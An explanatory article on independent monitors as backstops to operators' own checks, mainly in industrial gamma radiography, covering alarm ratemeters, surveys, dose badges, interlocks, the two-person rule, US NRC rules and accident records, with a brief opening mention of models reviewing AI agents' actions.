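# Independent monitors as a backstop to operators' own checks in hazardous work

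## What does an independent monitor add to an operator's own check?

An independent monitor is a device, person or program that looks for a dangerous state without relying on the worker's own check. In most hazardous jobs the worker checks first, by measuring the radiation, looking at the gauge or rereading the label. Employers and regulators add a monitor in case somebody skips that check or gets it wrong. Factories put monitors around automated machines, hospitals use a second nurse, and companies that run AI agents (AI models that take actions with tools over many steps) use other models to review the agents' actions. Industrial radiography, which uses radiation to find flaws in metal, has used independent monitors for decades, and its regulators publish detailed accounts of accidents.

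### One shot of gamma radiography

To inspect a weld, a radiographer places film on one side of it and the end of a hollow guide tube on the other. The tube leads back to the "camera", a heavy shielded container with a small capsule of radioactive metal inside, usually iridium-192. A cable runs about twenty feet from the back of the camera to a hand crank. The radiographer turns the crank to move the capsule (the source) out of its shield and along the tube to the weld, where its gamma rays pass through the metal and darken the film. When the exposure time is up, the radiographer cranks the source back. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1988 proposal, *Safety Requirements for Industrial Radiographic Equipment*, describes this sequence, which is followed by a survey with a hand-held radiation meter.

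Radiographers do the survey because they cannot see, hear or feel whether the source has fully returned to the camera. It may have broken off its cable or stuck in the tube, or the radiographer may have forgotten to crank it back. McGuire and Peabody (1982), in the training manual *Working Safely in Gamma Radiography*, tell the radiographer to watch the needle while approaching the camera, pass the meter along the guide tube and then check the front of the camera, where a source that is not quite all the way in can send out a thin beam. Last, the radiographer holds the meter against a spot on the camera with a known reading, and locks the source in. They warn that if a reading looks wrong, the radiographer will want to believe that the meter is broken, but should assume that the source is out. *§ 34.49 Radiation surveys*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), requires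 the survey after every exposure.

The curie measures the strength of a source. The roentgen measures the ionization that the source's rays cause in air, so survey meters read in roentgens per hour. The rem measures dose to a person, and for gamma rays one roentgen equals about one rem. A curie is 37 billion disintegrations per second and a sievert is 100 rem, according to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Guidance for Radiation Accident Management*. McGuire and Peabody compare dose rate to a car's speedometer and dose to its odometer.

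A typical 100-curie iridium source gives about 450 rem per hour at one foot, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 99-04* (1999). A worker standing there passes the annual limit of 5 rem in about 40 seconds, and within about half an hour receives a dose that has an even chance of being fatal. Touching the capsule for less than a second causes a serious burn.

### The terms, from a shot that went wrong

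On December 18, 2025, a three-person radiography crew in Great Falls, Montana, was setting up its next shot when the assistant reached for the camera's lock and found it already in the unlocked position. The source, 64 curies of iridium-192, was still out of the camera. Nobody had done a radiation survey, because the survey meter was back at the crank. Nobody had heard an alarm ratemeter either, a worn device that sounds when the dose rate passes a preset level. NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 06, 2026* (2026) gives the employer's first estimate of the exposure as about five minutes at roughly a foot from the source, on the shielded side of the metal block that narrows its beam.

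The crew is the *operator*, a term that also covers a machine or an AI agent doing a hazardous task. The survey is its *self-check*. The alarm is an independent monitor acting as a *backstop*, a safeguard that matters only when an earlier one has failed. Those five minutes were a *demand*, a time when the dangerous state exists and the monitor is needed.

A *miss* is a demand on which a check or monitor gives no effective warning or action, so a working alarm that the operator doesn't hear counts as a miss. *Lessons Learned from Accidents in Industrial Radiography* (International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1998) describes an accident in which both the radiographer's survey and his alarm missed. He surveyed only the rear of his camera, then carried it to his truck with the source not fully inside. His alarm was working, but he later reported that he had not heard it over nearby machinery.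 He received 90 millisieverts (9 rem).

A *false alarm* is a warning given when the dangerous state does not exist. Designers balance false alarms against missed ones when they choose the alarm's set point. It has to be low enough that the alarm sounds before a worker gets close to a bare source, and high enough that the alarm stays quiet beside a camera with the source shielded inside.

When two safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 26, 2025* (2025) describes a case from November 2025 in which a trainee in Illinois stood over a 37-curie source that was still out and took hold of the equipment containing it. His way of working removed both his own check, because he was not looking at his survey meter, and the monitor, because he was not wearing his alarm or dose badge.

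The alarm's main advantage over a second look at the survey meter is that it keeps measuring when the worker has stopped. NRC points out that radiographers sometimes have to put the meter down to move equipment, and that the alarm keeps monitoring the field without anyone having to read a dial. A self-check also measures the field only at the time it is made. In another of the IAEA cases, from 1992, a radiographer surveyed as he approached a camera hanging six metres above the floor, then moved the camera to lock it. Moving it after the survey apparently shifted the source about 10 centimetres out. A continuous monitor can detect such a change, but he had switched his alarm off to save the battery while doing paperwork. The estimated dose to his hand was 8.8 sieverts.

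### Recording, warning and stopping

Radiographers also wear a dose badge, a piece of film or crystal that records the radiation it receives. The badge has its own sensor and needs no attention, but it is not a backstop because a laboratory must read it before anyone knows the dose.

Timing matters because a badge shows a dose only after the worker has received it. A British radiographer checked an enclosure with a meter that had a flat battery, got no response, and went in to set up the next job while the source was still exposed. He was not wearing an alarm, though his company had them. RELIR's *Gamma NDT overexposure from non-retracted source*, from an online collection of radiation incidents, gives his badge reading as 43 millisieverts. A blood test was consistent with that reading, but the badge did nothing to reduce the dose. In Great Falls, the badges were sent for rush processing,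 and their readings (1.339, 1.068 and 0.136 rem) appear in the NRC's record only in an update of January 5, eighteen days after the shot. Without a rush the wait can be longer, since the eCFR requires film badges to be replaced only once a month. The IAEA collection includes a worker in a country with no regulator who already had symptoms of radiation sickness when his badge showed 5 sieverts over two weeks.

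By the definition above, a badge misses every demand, however accurate it is, because it records an exposure but cannot interrupt it. The record can still protect people from later exposures. In 1976, a routine badge reading revealed that a radiographer on a pipe-laying barge had freed a stuck source with a welding torch and contaminated himself. He had kept using the damaged source until the reading came back.

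An alarm ratemeter gives its warning in time, but a person has to hear it, believe it and move away. An *interlock* physically prevents or stops an action while the dangerous state exists. At permanent radiography rooms, one option under the US rules is an entrance control that cuts the radiation level when somebody walks in. This protection doesn't depend on the worker's hearing or judgement, but it does depend on other staff keeping the interlock connected. At one site in the IAEA collection, staff disconnected a door interlock while replacing an X-ray unit in 1982 and never reconnected it. A year later a radiographer walked in with the beam on and held his thumb in it for about five seconds.

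Some devices fall in between. A pocket dosimeter shows the accumulated dose on the spot, but it can warn only a worker who thinks to look at it.

### The two factors

The value of a backstop comes down to a short formula:

P(harm on a demand) = P(self-check misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the self-check missed)

P stands for probability. On a demand, the source is out, and the worker is harmed only if the survey fails to reveal it and the alarm then fails too. The formula slightly overestimates the risk, because workers sometimes escape harm by luck when both safeguards fail. In Great Falls both failed, but the assistant happened to notice the lock, and all three doses stayed under the annual limit.

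The last term is the *conditional miss probability*, and it can differ greatly from the monitor's average miss rate. In an invented example, sources stay out on 1,000 occasions and the survey misses 100 of them. The alarm fails on 50 of the 1,000, an average miss rate of 5 percent. If those failures fall at random, about 5 of them coincide with the survey's misses, and 5 workers come to harm. But if workers who leave the meter behind also tend to leave the alarm switched off, 40 of the 50 failures might coincide with the survey's misses, and 40 workers would come to harm. The alarm's average miss rate would still be 5 percent, but it would prevent only 60 of the 100 accidents instead of 95. A cruder alarm that failed at random on 200 of the 1,000 occasions would allow only about 20 accidents, so it would be the better backstop.

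The average is misleading because it includes the 900 demands where the survey works. In those cases the radiographer already knows that the source is out, so the alarm adds nothing. Its value depends only on how it performs in the other 100, when the survey fails.

Routine testing has the same weakness. The NRC tells radiographers to check the alarm's battery and set point and to make sure that it sounds in a test field. These checks are worth doing, but they show only that the alarm can sound when a careful person has switched it on. The alarm is needed when people have not been careful, as at a Montana refinery in November 1998, where two radiographers skipped the survey after a shot. Both carried alarms, but one was switched off and the other did not sound, and the men received 4 and 12 rem in about six minutes.

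The conditional miss probability depends on why the self-check failed. A flat battery in the survey meter hardly changes the chance of a flat battery in the alarm, so an alarm on the British radiographer's belt would probably have worked. An alarm is less likely to help a worker who doesn't pick up the meter because they are in a hurry, since they may have left the alarm in the truck for the same reason.

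An operator's check and an independent monitor can also fail for the same physical reason, even when nobody is in a hurry. In RELIR's *Lost radiography source leading to exposure of many personnel*, a source came off its cable close to the camera, whose shielding stood between it and the crew at the crank. The dose rate at the crank dropped, as it would have if the source had returned to the camera. The crew had not used the meter properly to confirm the return, and the source fell out during dismantling and lay on the site for five days, irradiating 78 people. An alarm worn at the crank would have been behind the same shielding as the meter. It could have detected the source only once someone wearing it walked round to the guide tube.

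### Independent of what?

The NRC notice describes the survey meter and the alarm as instruments that "act as backups to each other". They are separate instruments, but whether they are independent depends on what "independent" means. People use the word in at least four senses, and two instruments can be independent in one sense but not in another.

The most obvious way for a monitor to be independent is to use a different sensor. One radiography enclosure in the IAEA collection had one alarm for an open door and another for radiation. The radiographer wanted some air, so he propped the door open and turned off the door alarm with a switch that also disabled the radiation alarm. He later walked in without a survey meter while an 81-curie cobalt source was still exposed, and a production co-ordinator followed him.

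Under the formula, a monitor adds more when its failures have different causes from the operator's, and this is possible even if the two share nearly everything else. In another IAEA case, two workers at the end of a twelve-hour shift drove to a remote part of a construction site and found that they had left both their survey meter and their personal alarms at the base. They did the job anyway. The source stuck in the guide tube, which they coiled up and put in the back of their van. Radiation alarms inside the base went off as they drove in. Those alarms were on the same employer's premises and detected the same kind of radiation as the ones left behind, and differed only in that they did not depend on two tired workers remembering to bring them.

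A second worker with ordinary equipment may catch what the operator missed, without new technology or an outside inspector. At a British power station, a radiographer fell on a stairway at night, and the source slid out of its container into a cardboard box of loose parts. He and three people who came to help were near it, and none of them wore an alarm, although alarms were available for the work. The source was discovered an hour and a half later, when another radiographer arrived to take over and his alarm sounded. According to RELIR's *Poorly maintained radiography container*, the highest of the four doses was 9.2 millisieverts.

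Operators may also have an interest in hiding what a monitor would record. The IAEA describes a 1990 case in which a radiographer, who was also his company's radiation protection officer, saw his equipment fall from the side of a tank and took off his dose badge. He later admitted to investigators that he had wanted to conceal the exposure he thought he might have received. A badge can have its own sensor and a laboratory to read it, but it still depends on being worn by someone who may not want his dose recorded.

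Outsiders with no stake in the answer may lack the evidence to find it. After the Illinois accident, inspectors from the state's emergency management agency tried to establish the dose to the trainee's hand. The trainee had worn no badge, so they had to rely on statements and on ten recorded re-enactments in which he showed them how he had picked up the equipment. They estimated about 30 rem and the company estimated 49, against a legal limit of 50. NRC's report contains no measurement that could settle which estimate was closer.

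## How is the backstop in industrial radiography designed?

The US rules for radiography, in Part 34 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, date from 1965, but two later revisions produced the backstop that American crews work with today. A 1990 NRC rule made alarm ratemeters compulsory and set standards for cameras. NRC's *Licenses for Industrial Radiography and Radiation Safety Requirements for Industrial Radiographic Operations* (1997) rewrote all of Part 34 and required a second trained person at every job outside a permanent radiography room. Most states now license radioactive materials themselves under compatible rules, so many companies deal with a state regulator instead of the NRC. In 1988 such "Agreement States" had issued about two-thirds of the country's 1,100 radiography licences.

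The 1988 proposal, which led to the first of these revisions, lists four equipment faults that can leave a source exposed. The source can slip out of its shield after the radiographer has cranked it back but before it is locked in. It can come off its cable and stay in the guide tube, or come off and drop out of the far end onto the ground. It can also jam in a damaged tube. Each layer of protection deals with only some of these faults.

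### The lock and the position indicator

Under the current rule, the camera must lock the source in automatically when the radiographer cranks it all the way back, and only a deliberate action at the camera can release it. This keeps a returned source from slipping out. The lock can't secure a source that never came back, but an open lock is a clue that somebody may notice, as the assistant in Great Falls did.

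The rule relies on prevention to deal with detached sources. The connector between source and cable must hold even if someone cranks the source outside the tube. A stop at the far end of the tube must keep the source from falling out, and the tube must withstand crushing and kinking. The source assembly also carries the words "DANGER—RADIOACTIVE" to warn anyone who finds it. In Morocco in 1984, a labourer took a fallen source home, and eight members of his family died. A voluntary industry standard had covered much of the equipment's design since 1981, but NRC concluded that some manufacturers were not following it.

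The 1988 proposal also called for a visible indicator on the camera to show whether the source was in its shielded position. In one acceptable design, a small ball on the source assembly triggered the indicator. Because this design detected the ball's position rather than radiation, the indicator could show "safe" with the capsule still in the tube if the capsule broke off beyond the ball. The NRC said that the indicator was no substitute for a working survey meter. The camera requirements spelled out in the 1997 rule include the automatic lock but not the indicator.

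### The survey

A survey after the exposure can reveal all four faults more reliably than any other layer can. Before 1997, the radiographer had to carry the meter in a full circle around the camera. The NRC replaced this with a survey of the camera and guide tube on the way in, which the radiographer must finish before changing the film, moving the end of the tube or taking the equipment apart. One commenter said the agency had been fining companies for not doing the full circle exactly as written. The new wording focuses on the purpose of the survey rather than the exact movements.

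A dead meter can make an area seem free of radiation when it isn't, so the rule requires the meter to be checked on each day of use and calibrated every six months. The first draft of the rule would have let radiographers do the daily check by holding the meter to the camera's outlet. A commenter pointed out that if the source was not properly shielded and the meter was broken, the test itself could cause an overexposure, so the NRC changed the method to a small check source "or other appropriate means". Five commenters wanted to keep calibrating every three months because field meters get rough treatment. The NRC answered that meters seldom fail by drifting out of calibration and that the daily check would catch the more common failures.

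None of this helps if the radiographer doesn't do the survey.

### Why the NRC made the alarm compulsory

From 1979 to 1983, radiographers were 4 percent of US radiation workers but had 18 percent of the overexposures. In the decade to 1984, radiography accounted for almost 60 percent of the worst overexposures that NRC licensees reported, those above 25 rem to the whole body or 375 rem to the extremities. These figures come from the 1988 proposal and cover only reported cases. NRC believed that many more incidents did not meet the criteria for reporting.

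Equipment problems contributed to about 40 percent of the reported overexposures, which was the argument for better cameras. But a broken connector usually hurts a radiographer only if nobody finds out that the source is still in the tube. According to the proposal, in many cases the radiographer did not use the survey meter, used it wrongly or had a defective one. The proposal also describes crews working under production pressure, often in bad weather, and sometimes an assistant left to do the job without direct supervision.

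A committee of NRC and state officials suggested the alarm. The committee was set up in 1980, partly because of a serious accident in California the year before. Canada already required alarms for trainee radiographers, and nuclear power plants used them fairly widely, but few American radiographers had one. The NRC put the price at $325 per alarm, or $1,625 for a typical company with five full-time radiographers.

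The proposal presents the alarm as a complement to the survey meter and explicitly not as a replacement. The final rule appeared on January 10, 1990 and took effect a year later, according to NRC's *Enforcement of Safety Requirements for Radiographers* (1991). The NRC changed its enforcement policy at the same time, making it a serious violation to work without an alarm or to skip the survey, so meeting one requirement did not excuse a company from the other. In the 18 months before the 1991 notice, the agency removed six radiographers from licensed work for reasons that included failing to survey.

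At a workshop in Houston in December 1994, some participants said that the rule had backfired because radiographers were waiting for the alarm to sound instead of doing the survey to check whether the source was out. They asked the NRC to stop requiring alarms at all times. The NRC kept the requirement and replied that overexposures had decreased since it took effect. This is weak evidence that the alarms themselves helped. The agency gave no figures, and the new camera standards were coming into force between 1992 and 1996, so safer equipment could account for some or all of the decrease.

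### What counts as an alarm

An alarm ratemeter must sound at 500 milliroentgens per hour, or about 500 millirem per hour, to within 20 percent. In 1988 the NRC expected this level to reliably warn radiographers before they came within about 10 feet of a fairly weak bare source.

Whether the alarm also stays quiet beside a shielded source depends on the camera. The old limit on radiation from a camera applied six inches from its surface. With the compact uranium shielding that manufacturers had begun using, a camera could meet that limit and still give 800 mR/h at the surface, so an alarm held against it could have sounded with the source safely inside. In the same rule, the NRC adopted an industry standard that allows at most 50 mR/h at 5 centimetres, which makes such false alarms less likely.

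The rule requires that the alarm level be adjustable only by "special means," which makes it harder for a wearer annoyed by the noise to raise the level and still seem to be wearing a working alarm.

In 1992 an NRC inspector found radiographers using a Victoreen personal dosimeter that chirped faster as the radiation grew stronger and kept a running total of the dose. The inspector cited the company for two violations because the device was not set to sound at 500 mR/h and anyone with a common screwdriver could change its setting. Combs (1992), in *Alarming Ratemeters*, an internal NRC memo, concluded that the company should instead have received a single, more serious citation for not using an alarm ratemeter, since the dosimeter could not be set to alarm at any preset dose rate.

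With a chirping device, someone who works near sources all day hears chirps all day and has to judge when they have become too fast. A preset alarm sounds at a level chosen in advance, so the wearer doesn't have to make that judgement. The 1980 committee had already specified alarms and "not chirpers".

Two periodic tests, which engineers call *proof tests*, are meant to expose hidden faults. The wearer must check that the alarm sounds at the start of each shift, and the company must check the alarm's response to radiation once a year. The shift check can find a flat battery or a dead speaker, but it may not find an alarm that has drifted to the wrong trigger level. Such an alarm could beep normally every morning until the annual test. A fault that begins during a shift can stay hidden until the next test, unless the alarm is needed before then.

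Loud worksites were a harder problem. In 1994 the NRC proposed requiring alarms to be able to alert the wearer in any surroundings. Nine commenters objected, and companies at the Houston workshop said such alarms would be extremely difficult and costly to obtain. The agency dropped the requirement and now expects companies to make a reasonable attempt to choose alarms that suit their working conditions. An alarm can therefore pass every test in the rule and still be too quiet to hear next to a compressor.

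Some electronic dosimeters can also sound an alarm at a preset dose rate. The 1997 rule lets radiographers use them in place of a pocket dosimeter, but not in place of the alarm ratemeter. The NRC did not explain this choice. One effect is that a single dead battery cannot disable both the alarm and the dose reading.

### How far from the source the alarm sounds

Gamma rays from a small source spread out in all directions, so the dose rate falls with the square of the distance. Twice as far away, it is a quarter as strong. The distance at which an alarm sounds is therefore

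D = √(Γ × A ÷ R)

where Γ is the source constant (the dose rate one foot from a one-curie source), A is the activity in curies and R is the alarm level. The NRC's 1999 figure for 100 curies of iridium-192, 450 rem per hour at one foot, makes Γ 4.5 rem per hour per curie. For a bare 50-curie source and an alarm level of 0.5 rem per hour:

D = √(4.5 × 50 ÷ 0.5) = √450 ≈ 21 feet

With the permitted error of 20 percent, the first beep can come anywhere from about 19 to 24 feet from the source. A radiographer walking towards the source at an ordinary pace of 4 feet per second would reach it about five seconds later.

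A 100-curie source would set off the alarm at 30 feet and an 11-curie source at 10 feet, which fits the NRC's remark about weaker sources. The square-root relationship also limits the effect of an error in the alarm's set point. If the set point had drifted to double its proper level, the alarm would still sound 15 feet from the 50-curie source.

The same arithmetic shows why the alarm level could not be much lower. As a 50-curie source comes out of the front of the camera, the dose rate at the crank, 20 feet away, is briefly about 560 millirem per hour, just over the alarm level. It falls as the source moves away down the tube. Radiographers can expect a short alarm as the source goes out and another as it comes back, so the 1997 rule requires emergency steps only when the alarm sounds *unexpectedly*.

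Some companies at the Houston workshop wanted permission to set their alarms lower. NRC refused, reasoning that people who hear frequent alarms are more likely to switch them off. With the source 30 feet from the crank, for example, the dose rate at the crank would be 250 millirem per hour, so an alarm set at 100 would sound for the whole exposure unless something blocked the radiation.

These distances assume no shielding between the source and the alarm. Radiographers often fit the end of the guide tube with a collimator, a block of shielding that lets the beam out in one direction and weakens it in the others. If the collimator cuts the dose rate by some factor, the alarm distance behind it shrinks by the square root of that factor.

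The Great Falls accident gives a rough idea of how much a collimator reduces the dose rate. A bare 64-curie source would produce 288 rem per hour at one foot, or 24 rem in five minutes. The highest badge reading was 1.3 rem. If that time and distance, the employer's first estimate, were about right, the collimator had cut the dose rate by a factor of about 18. Behind a collimator like that, the alarm distance for the 50-curie source drops from 21 feet to 5, and the radiographer has little more than a second to react. The distance is still 21 feet in the open beam.

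So the warning a radiographer gets depends partly on which side they approach from. By the same rough estimate, a working alarm in Great Falls would have sounded about 6 feet from the source even on the shielded side, so the collimator alone does not explain why nobody heard one.

### The second person

The two-person rule began when Local 2 of the International Union of Operating Engineers petitioned the NRC to require at least two radiography workers at temporary jobsites. Of the 38 comments on the petition, 35 supported it. The agency included a version of the requirement in its 1994 proposal, and 42 comments supported that version while 11 opposed it.

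The opponents mainly objected to the cost. The NRC estimated that a company that had to hire extra assistants would pay between $5,000 and $53,000 a year. Some commenters suggested cheaper versions, in which a security guard could be the second person or the company's radiation safety officer could decide when a job needed two people. Another pointed out that in a factory a single radiographer might be able to lock everyone else out.

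Supporters argued that two people are safer than one, and the NRC agreed. A radiographer in a trench or high on a structure cannot always control who walks into the area. If that radiographer is hurt, somebody has to secure the source, give help and keep others away, which an untrained guard could not do safely. The agency also noted that its existing rules required direct surveillance of the area, so companies often already had to send more than one qualified person.

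The NRC expected the second person to prevent mistakes as well as deal with their consequences. It predicted fewer skipped surveys, unlocked cameras and badly guarded boundaries. It cited evidence from Louisiana and Texas, which had adopted two-person crews several years earlier and reported a significant reduction in incidents and exposures.

The 1997 rule requires the second person to "observe the operations". The NRC took this to mean direct observation, but in 2001 federal reviewers found that Texas allowed the second person to do other work during an exposure, such as developing film in a nearby darkroom. In 2005 the Organization of Agreement States, which represents state regulators, asked the NRC to delete the sentence about observing. It argued that the strict reading added unnecessary cost by keeping a qualified worker from other tasks.

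In *Industrial Radiographic Operations and Training* (2021), the NRC gave up its strict reading, saying that experience had shown it to be unnecessary. The second person must now be close enough, and aware enough of what is going on, to help or take charge and to keep others out. They can do other work nearby, for example in a darkroom while following the job by video. States may still require direct observation.

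After that change, the second person can still act as a rescuer and a guard, but is less effective as a monitor. Somebody developing film may come quickly when the radiographer shouts, but is less likely to notice that the radiographer has walked up to the camera without the meter. The Texas evidence doesn't show how much this matters. If crews there were already using the darkroom arrangement in the early 1990s, the improvement that the NRC cited in 1997 came from having a second person nearby, even one who wasn't watching. If the practice came later, the improvement is little evidence of how well the looser rule works.

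### Permanent radiography rooms

The requirement for a second person does not apply in a permanent radiography room, and workers there need not wear alarm ratemeters if other suitable alarms are in routine use. The room has to provide the backstop. If it has no entrance control to cut the radiation, each personnel entrance must have a warning light and an audible alarm. Radiation must trigger the light whenever the source is exposed, so the light responds to a stuck source even if the source seems from the crank to be back in its shield. The alarm must sound when anyone tries to enter while the source is exposed.

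The alarm sounds only when someone tries to enter, so it may not help a person already inside when the exposure starts. *Radiation Safety in Industrial Radiography* (2008), a draft IAEA guide for companies and national regulators, covers that situation more directly by listing emergency buttons or pull-cords for shielded rooms alongside door interlocks and warning signals. Part 34's section on permanent rooms does not mention such buttons or cords.

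In other respects, the IAEA draft covers much the same layers as the American rules, including personal alarms, survey meters and dosimeters. For work outside a shielded room, it adds patrols of the boundary. It also gives some responsibility to the client whose premises the crew is working on, whereas Part 34 places its duties on the radiography company.

In 1997 the NRC tightened the tests of room alarms, which companies had been testing every three months. Companies now have to test the light and sound with a radiation source each day before work starts, and test entrance controls every month. If an alarm or entrance control fails, work can continue for up to seven days while the company repairs it, but the crew must keep the area under continuous watch and wear alarm ratemeters, which then serve as the backup for the fixed alarm. This arrangement is sensible as long as somebody notices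 the failure. The daily test limits how long a failure of the light or sound can go unnoticed.

### The badge and the pocket dosimeter

Part 34 requires each worker to carry a pocket dosimeter, which can prompt earlier processing of the worker's dose badge. The dosimeter's scale ends at 200 millirem. Some commenters wanted a higher range, but NRC refused because an off-scale reading triggers the emergency procedures. If the company can't rule out radiation as the cause of that reading, it must send the badge for processing within 24 hours, and the worker may not handle sources again until the radiation safety officer or a delegate has determined the dose.

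Without that trigger, a high dose could go unnoticed for months, because the 1997 rule allows crystal badges to stay in use for three months. Several states had asked for monthly replacement. The NRC kept the monthly limit for film badges because damp and light leaks can spoil them.

Workers wear the badge on the trunk of the body, which also limits what it can detect. If a radiographer grips a guide tube with the source inside, the hand may be an inch from the source and the badge two feet away. By the inverse-square rule, the hand then receives more than 500 times the dose rate at the badge, so the badge reading can be unremarkable even when the hand is seriously burned.

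### The 2026 proposals

In 2026 the NRC proposed two sets of changes to Part 34, neither aimed at the alarm or the survey. Both were part of a wider rewrite of the NRC's rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

In the May proposal, NRC (2026) sets out these changes for radiography:

- Cameras and sources would no longer have to meet the industry standard of 1980, which a newer one has replaced. They would need an evaluation and an entry in the national registry of sources and devices. Other equipment, such as guide tubes, would have to meet its manufacturer's specifications.
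- A single requirement would combine the two-person rule with the separate duty to watch the area, in line with the 2021 interpretation.
- The registry entry for each source would determine how often a company tests it for leaks. The current interval is at most six months.
- Companies would keep fewer duplicate records at jobsites, and would no longer have to notify the NRC before working at a temporary site for more than 180 days in a year.
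- Several provisions that have expired or no longer apply would disappear.

The NRC's explanation of the proposal mentions no change to the alarm ratemeter, the survey after each exposure or the alarms at permanent rooms. The proposal's first item could still affect the alarm indirectly. The limit on radiation from the camera comes from the 1980 standard, and it helps keep the alarm quiet when the source is shielded. Under the proposal, this protection would depend on the standards reviewers apply when they register a camera.

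The July proposal concerns ALARA, a general principle of radiation protection that requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and not merely below the legal limit. The NRC wants to replace it with requirements based on the dose limits and more specific precautions. *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*, an article from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), lists Part 34 among the rules that the proposal would amend. The 1997 text of Part 34 uses the term ALARA in its definitions and in the duties of the radiation safety officer, so those are the likely places for a change.

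The annual limit would remain 5 rem, but a new procedure would let some workers receive up to 10 rem in one year if they stayed within 25 rem over five years. The NRC says it expects companies to use this sparingly, for work such as refuelling reactors. *NRC Radiation Framework Revisions*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, says the July proposal would not require licensees to change their current practices. The IAEA draft, by contrast, makes management responsible for keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

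Based on the published timetables, the May and July rules are both still proposals in early December 2026, although the president's order set a November 23 deadline for the final rules. The NRC's projected publication date for the May rule is March 31, 2027, according to McGuireWoods' *NRC Proposed Rule Eases Regulatory Burden on Radiopharmaceutical Licensees*. The July rule could take effect in early 2027.

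## How often has the radiography alarm caught what the survey missed?

Nobody has measured how often the alarm works when the survey has failed. The main evidence is accident files, which record many alarms that stayed silent and very few that gave a useful warning. This is partly because alarms fail and partly because a good warning seldom leads to an accident report.

Reece, Hill and colleagues (1995) at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory closely studied these files for the NRC in *Human Performance Evaluation of Industrial Radiography Exposure Events*. They searched the national database of events involving radioactive material for 1987 to 1994 and found 124 radiography records. They then merged the records that belonged together, which left 95 events.

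In 57 of the 95 events, someone's dose exceeded a legal limit, either in a single accident (21 events) or over weeks or months (36). Another 20 were single accidents with doses below the limit. Nine involved a badge that picked up radiation while nobody was wearing it, and nine were reported in too little detail to classify. *Human Performance Analysis of Industrial Radiography Radiation Exposure Events*, Reece and Hill's shorter account of the same work, puts 51 of the 124 individual exposures above the limit. The 57 events would require at least 57 such exposures, so even the basic totals are rough.

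The most common problem was a survey that the crew skipped or did badly (17 events), followed by a source that was not fully back in the camera (16). According to four reports, workers had switched off their alarm ratemeters or could not hear them. For 30 events, the records had too little information to determine what had gone wrong.

### Nineteen accidents, step by step

The Idaho researchers asked regulators for their files on 41 of the single accidents. Files on 26 arrived in time, and 19 of those had enough detail to reconstruct the accident. For each of the 19, they listed the crew's actions in order, marked the failures on a branching diagram of the job, and sorted the mistakes by type, such as not noticing a signal or not following a procedure.

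In 10 of the 19 accidents, the crew had not properly retracted the source. In seven of those 10, the survey failed as well. In the other three, the survey meter gave a high reading but the crew kept working, which Reece and colleagues took as a sign of poor decisions.

That criticism fits one of the three cases well. An assistant acting as radiographer and an untrained helper were working at night in a boiler when their meter went off scale. They had already reported that its battery was low, so they assumed it was broken, stopped using it and kept taking radiographs. The source had come off its cable, and the two men received 18 and 2 rem.

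In the other two cases, the crews believed the meter, and the dose came from trying to recover the source. One radiographer, in a dark and muddy trench, picked up the source with his bare hand, which received an estimated 1,500 rem. The other crew correctly roped off a larger area and called the radiation safety officer, who received 5 rem to the hand while freeing the source from a crimped tube.

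### What the alarms did

None of the 19 files mentioned an alarm ratemeter that had limited an overexposure. The researchers noted, however, that many of the files did not discuss alarms, and that alarms might still be preventing accidents in everyday work.

The useful cases for judging a backstop are those in which the survey failed. The branching diagrams show eight. The study's list of procedural mistakes adds two more in which the crew did not survey. In another two, the crew used a meter that read zero beside an exposed source. That makes 12 accidents in which the survey gave no effective warning, and the files contain the following information about the alarm in each:

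| The alarm | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Sounded, but the wearer heard it late | 1 |
| Was working, but nobody heard it | 1 |
| Stayed silent for no stated reason | 1 |
| Was switched off, or may never have been switched on | 2 |
| Was not used | 1 |
| Does not appear in the file | 6 |

The late warning came at the end of a working day on a pipeline. It was getting dark and the radiographer could not read his survey meter, so he counted the turns of the crank and relied on his alarm to detect whether the source was still out. He could not hear the alarm over a tractor while he was handling the camera, and heard it only when he went back to the pipe for the film. He shouted a warning and the crew left, but their pocket dosimeters had already gone off scale.

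An alarm did end this exposure, so the study's conclusion that alarms had no successes is slightly too harsh. But the radiographer had also used the alarm in place of the survey, the habit that people at the Houston workshop complained about in 1994.

Nobody heard the alarm of one radiographer, who was working at 1:30 a.m. with double ear protection. His survey meter read zero as he approached the camera. He realized this was wrong, because even a properly shielded camera gives a small reading, and told his partner to leave. The meter's batteries had lost contact, and it started working again when he tapped it. If he had touched the guide tube before backing away, his hand could have received 146 rem.

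In the case where the alarm stayed silent for unexplained reasons, the survey meter also read zero. The radiographer unscrewed the guide tube and saw the source sticking out of the camera. When a colleague later tapped the meter, it started working again.

A survey meter falsely read zero in four of the 12 accidents. An alarm, which has its own battery, should be most useful in this situation. In one of the four accidents the alarm went unheard, and in another it did not sound. The files on the other two do not mention an alarm, and the radiographer in one of those accidents received 7.8 rem.

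In most of the seven accidents outside the table, the crew already knew that the source was out, so an alarm could give them little new information. One radiographer switched his alarm off and kept working, loosening the guide tube with his fingers to see where the source was.

Some of the six crews whose files don't mention an alarm may not have been required to wear one, since the rule took effect only in January 1991. The accident summaries are undated, but one almost certainly describes the 1992 accident in the IAEA collection, which happened after the rule took effect. In that accident, the radiographer had switched off his alarm during paperwork.

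The database also didn't include events from Agreement States until 1991. Because those states had issued about two-thirds of the licences, a large share of the 95 events probably came after the rule, though this doesn't help to date any particular file.

The change in reporting also makes it hard to compare the years before and after the rule. The NRC later said that overexposures had decreased since alarms became compulsory. Reece and colleagues plotted the 95 events by quarter and found no significant change. There were slightly more events in 1993 and 1994, which they thought better reporting might explain.

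### Why successful warnings rarely reach the files

Suppose a source is still out, the radiographer skips the survey, and the alarm sounds at 20 feet. The radiographer backs away, cranks the source in and continues the job after a very small dose. No limit has been exceeded, so the event is unlikely to enter a database of overexposures. If the alarm stays silent, the same mistake can lead to a large dose, an investigation and a detailed file.

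The effect of this selection can be written as

share of successes in the files = s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

where s is the true chance that the alarm works after a missed survey, a is the chance that a success gets reported, and b is the chance that a failure gets reported.

In an invented example, surveys miss 1,000 exposed sources and the alarm works 900 times. If companies report every failure but only one success in 100, the files will contain 100 failures and 9 successes. Someone reading them would conclude that the alarm works about one time in 12, when it works nine times in 10.

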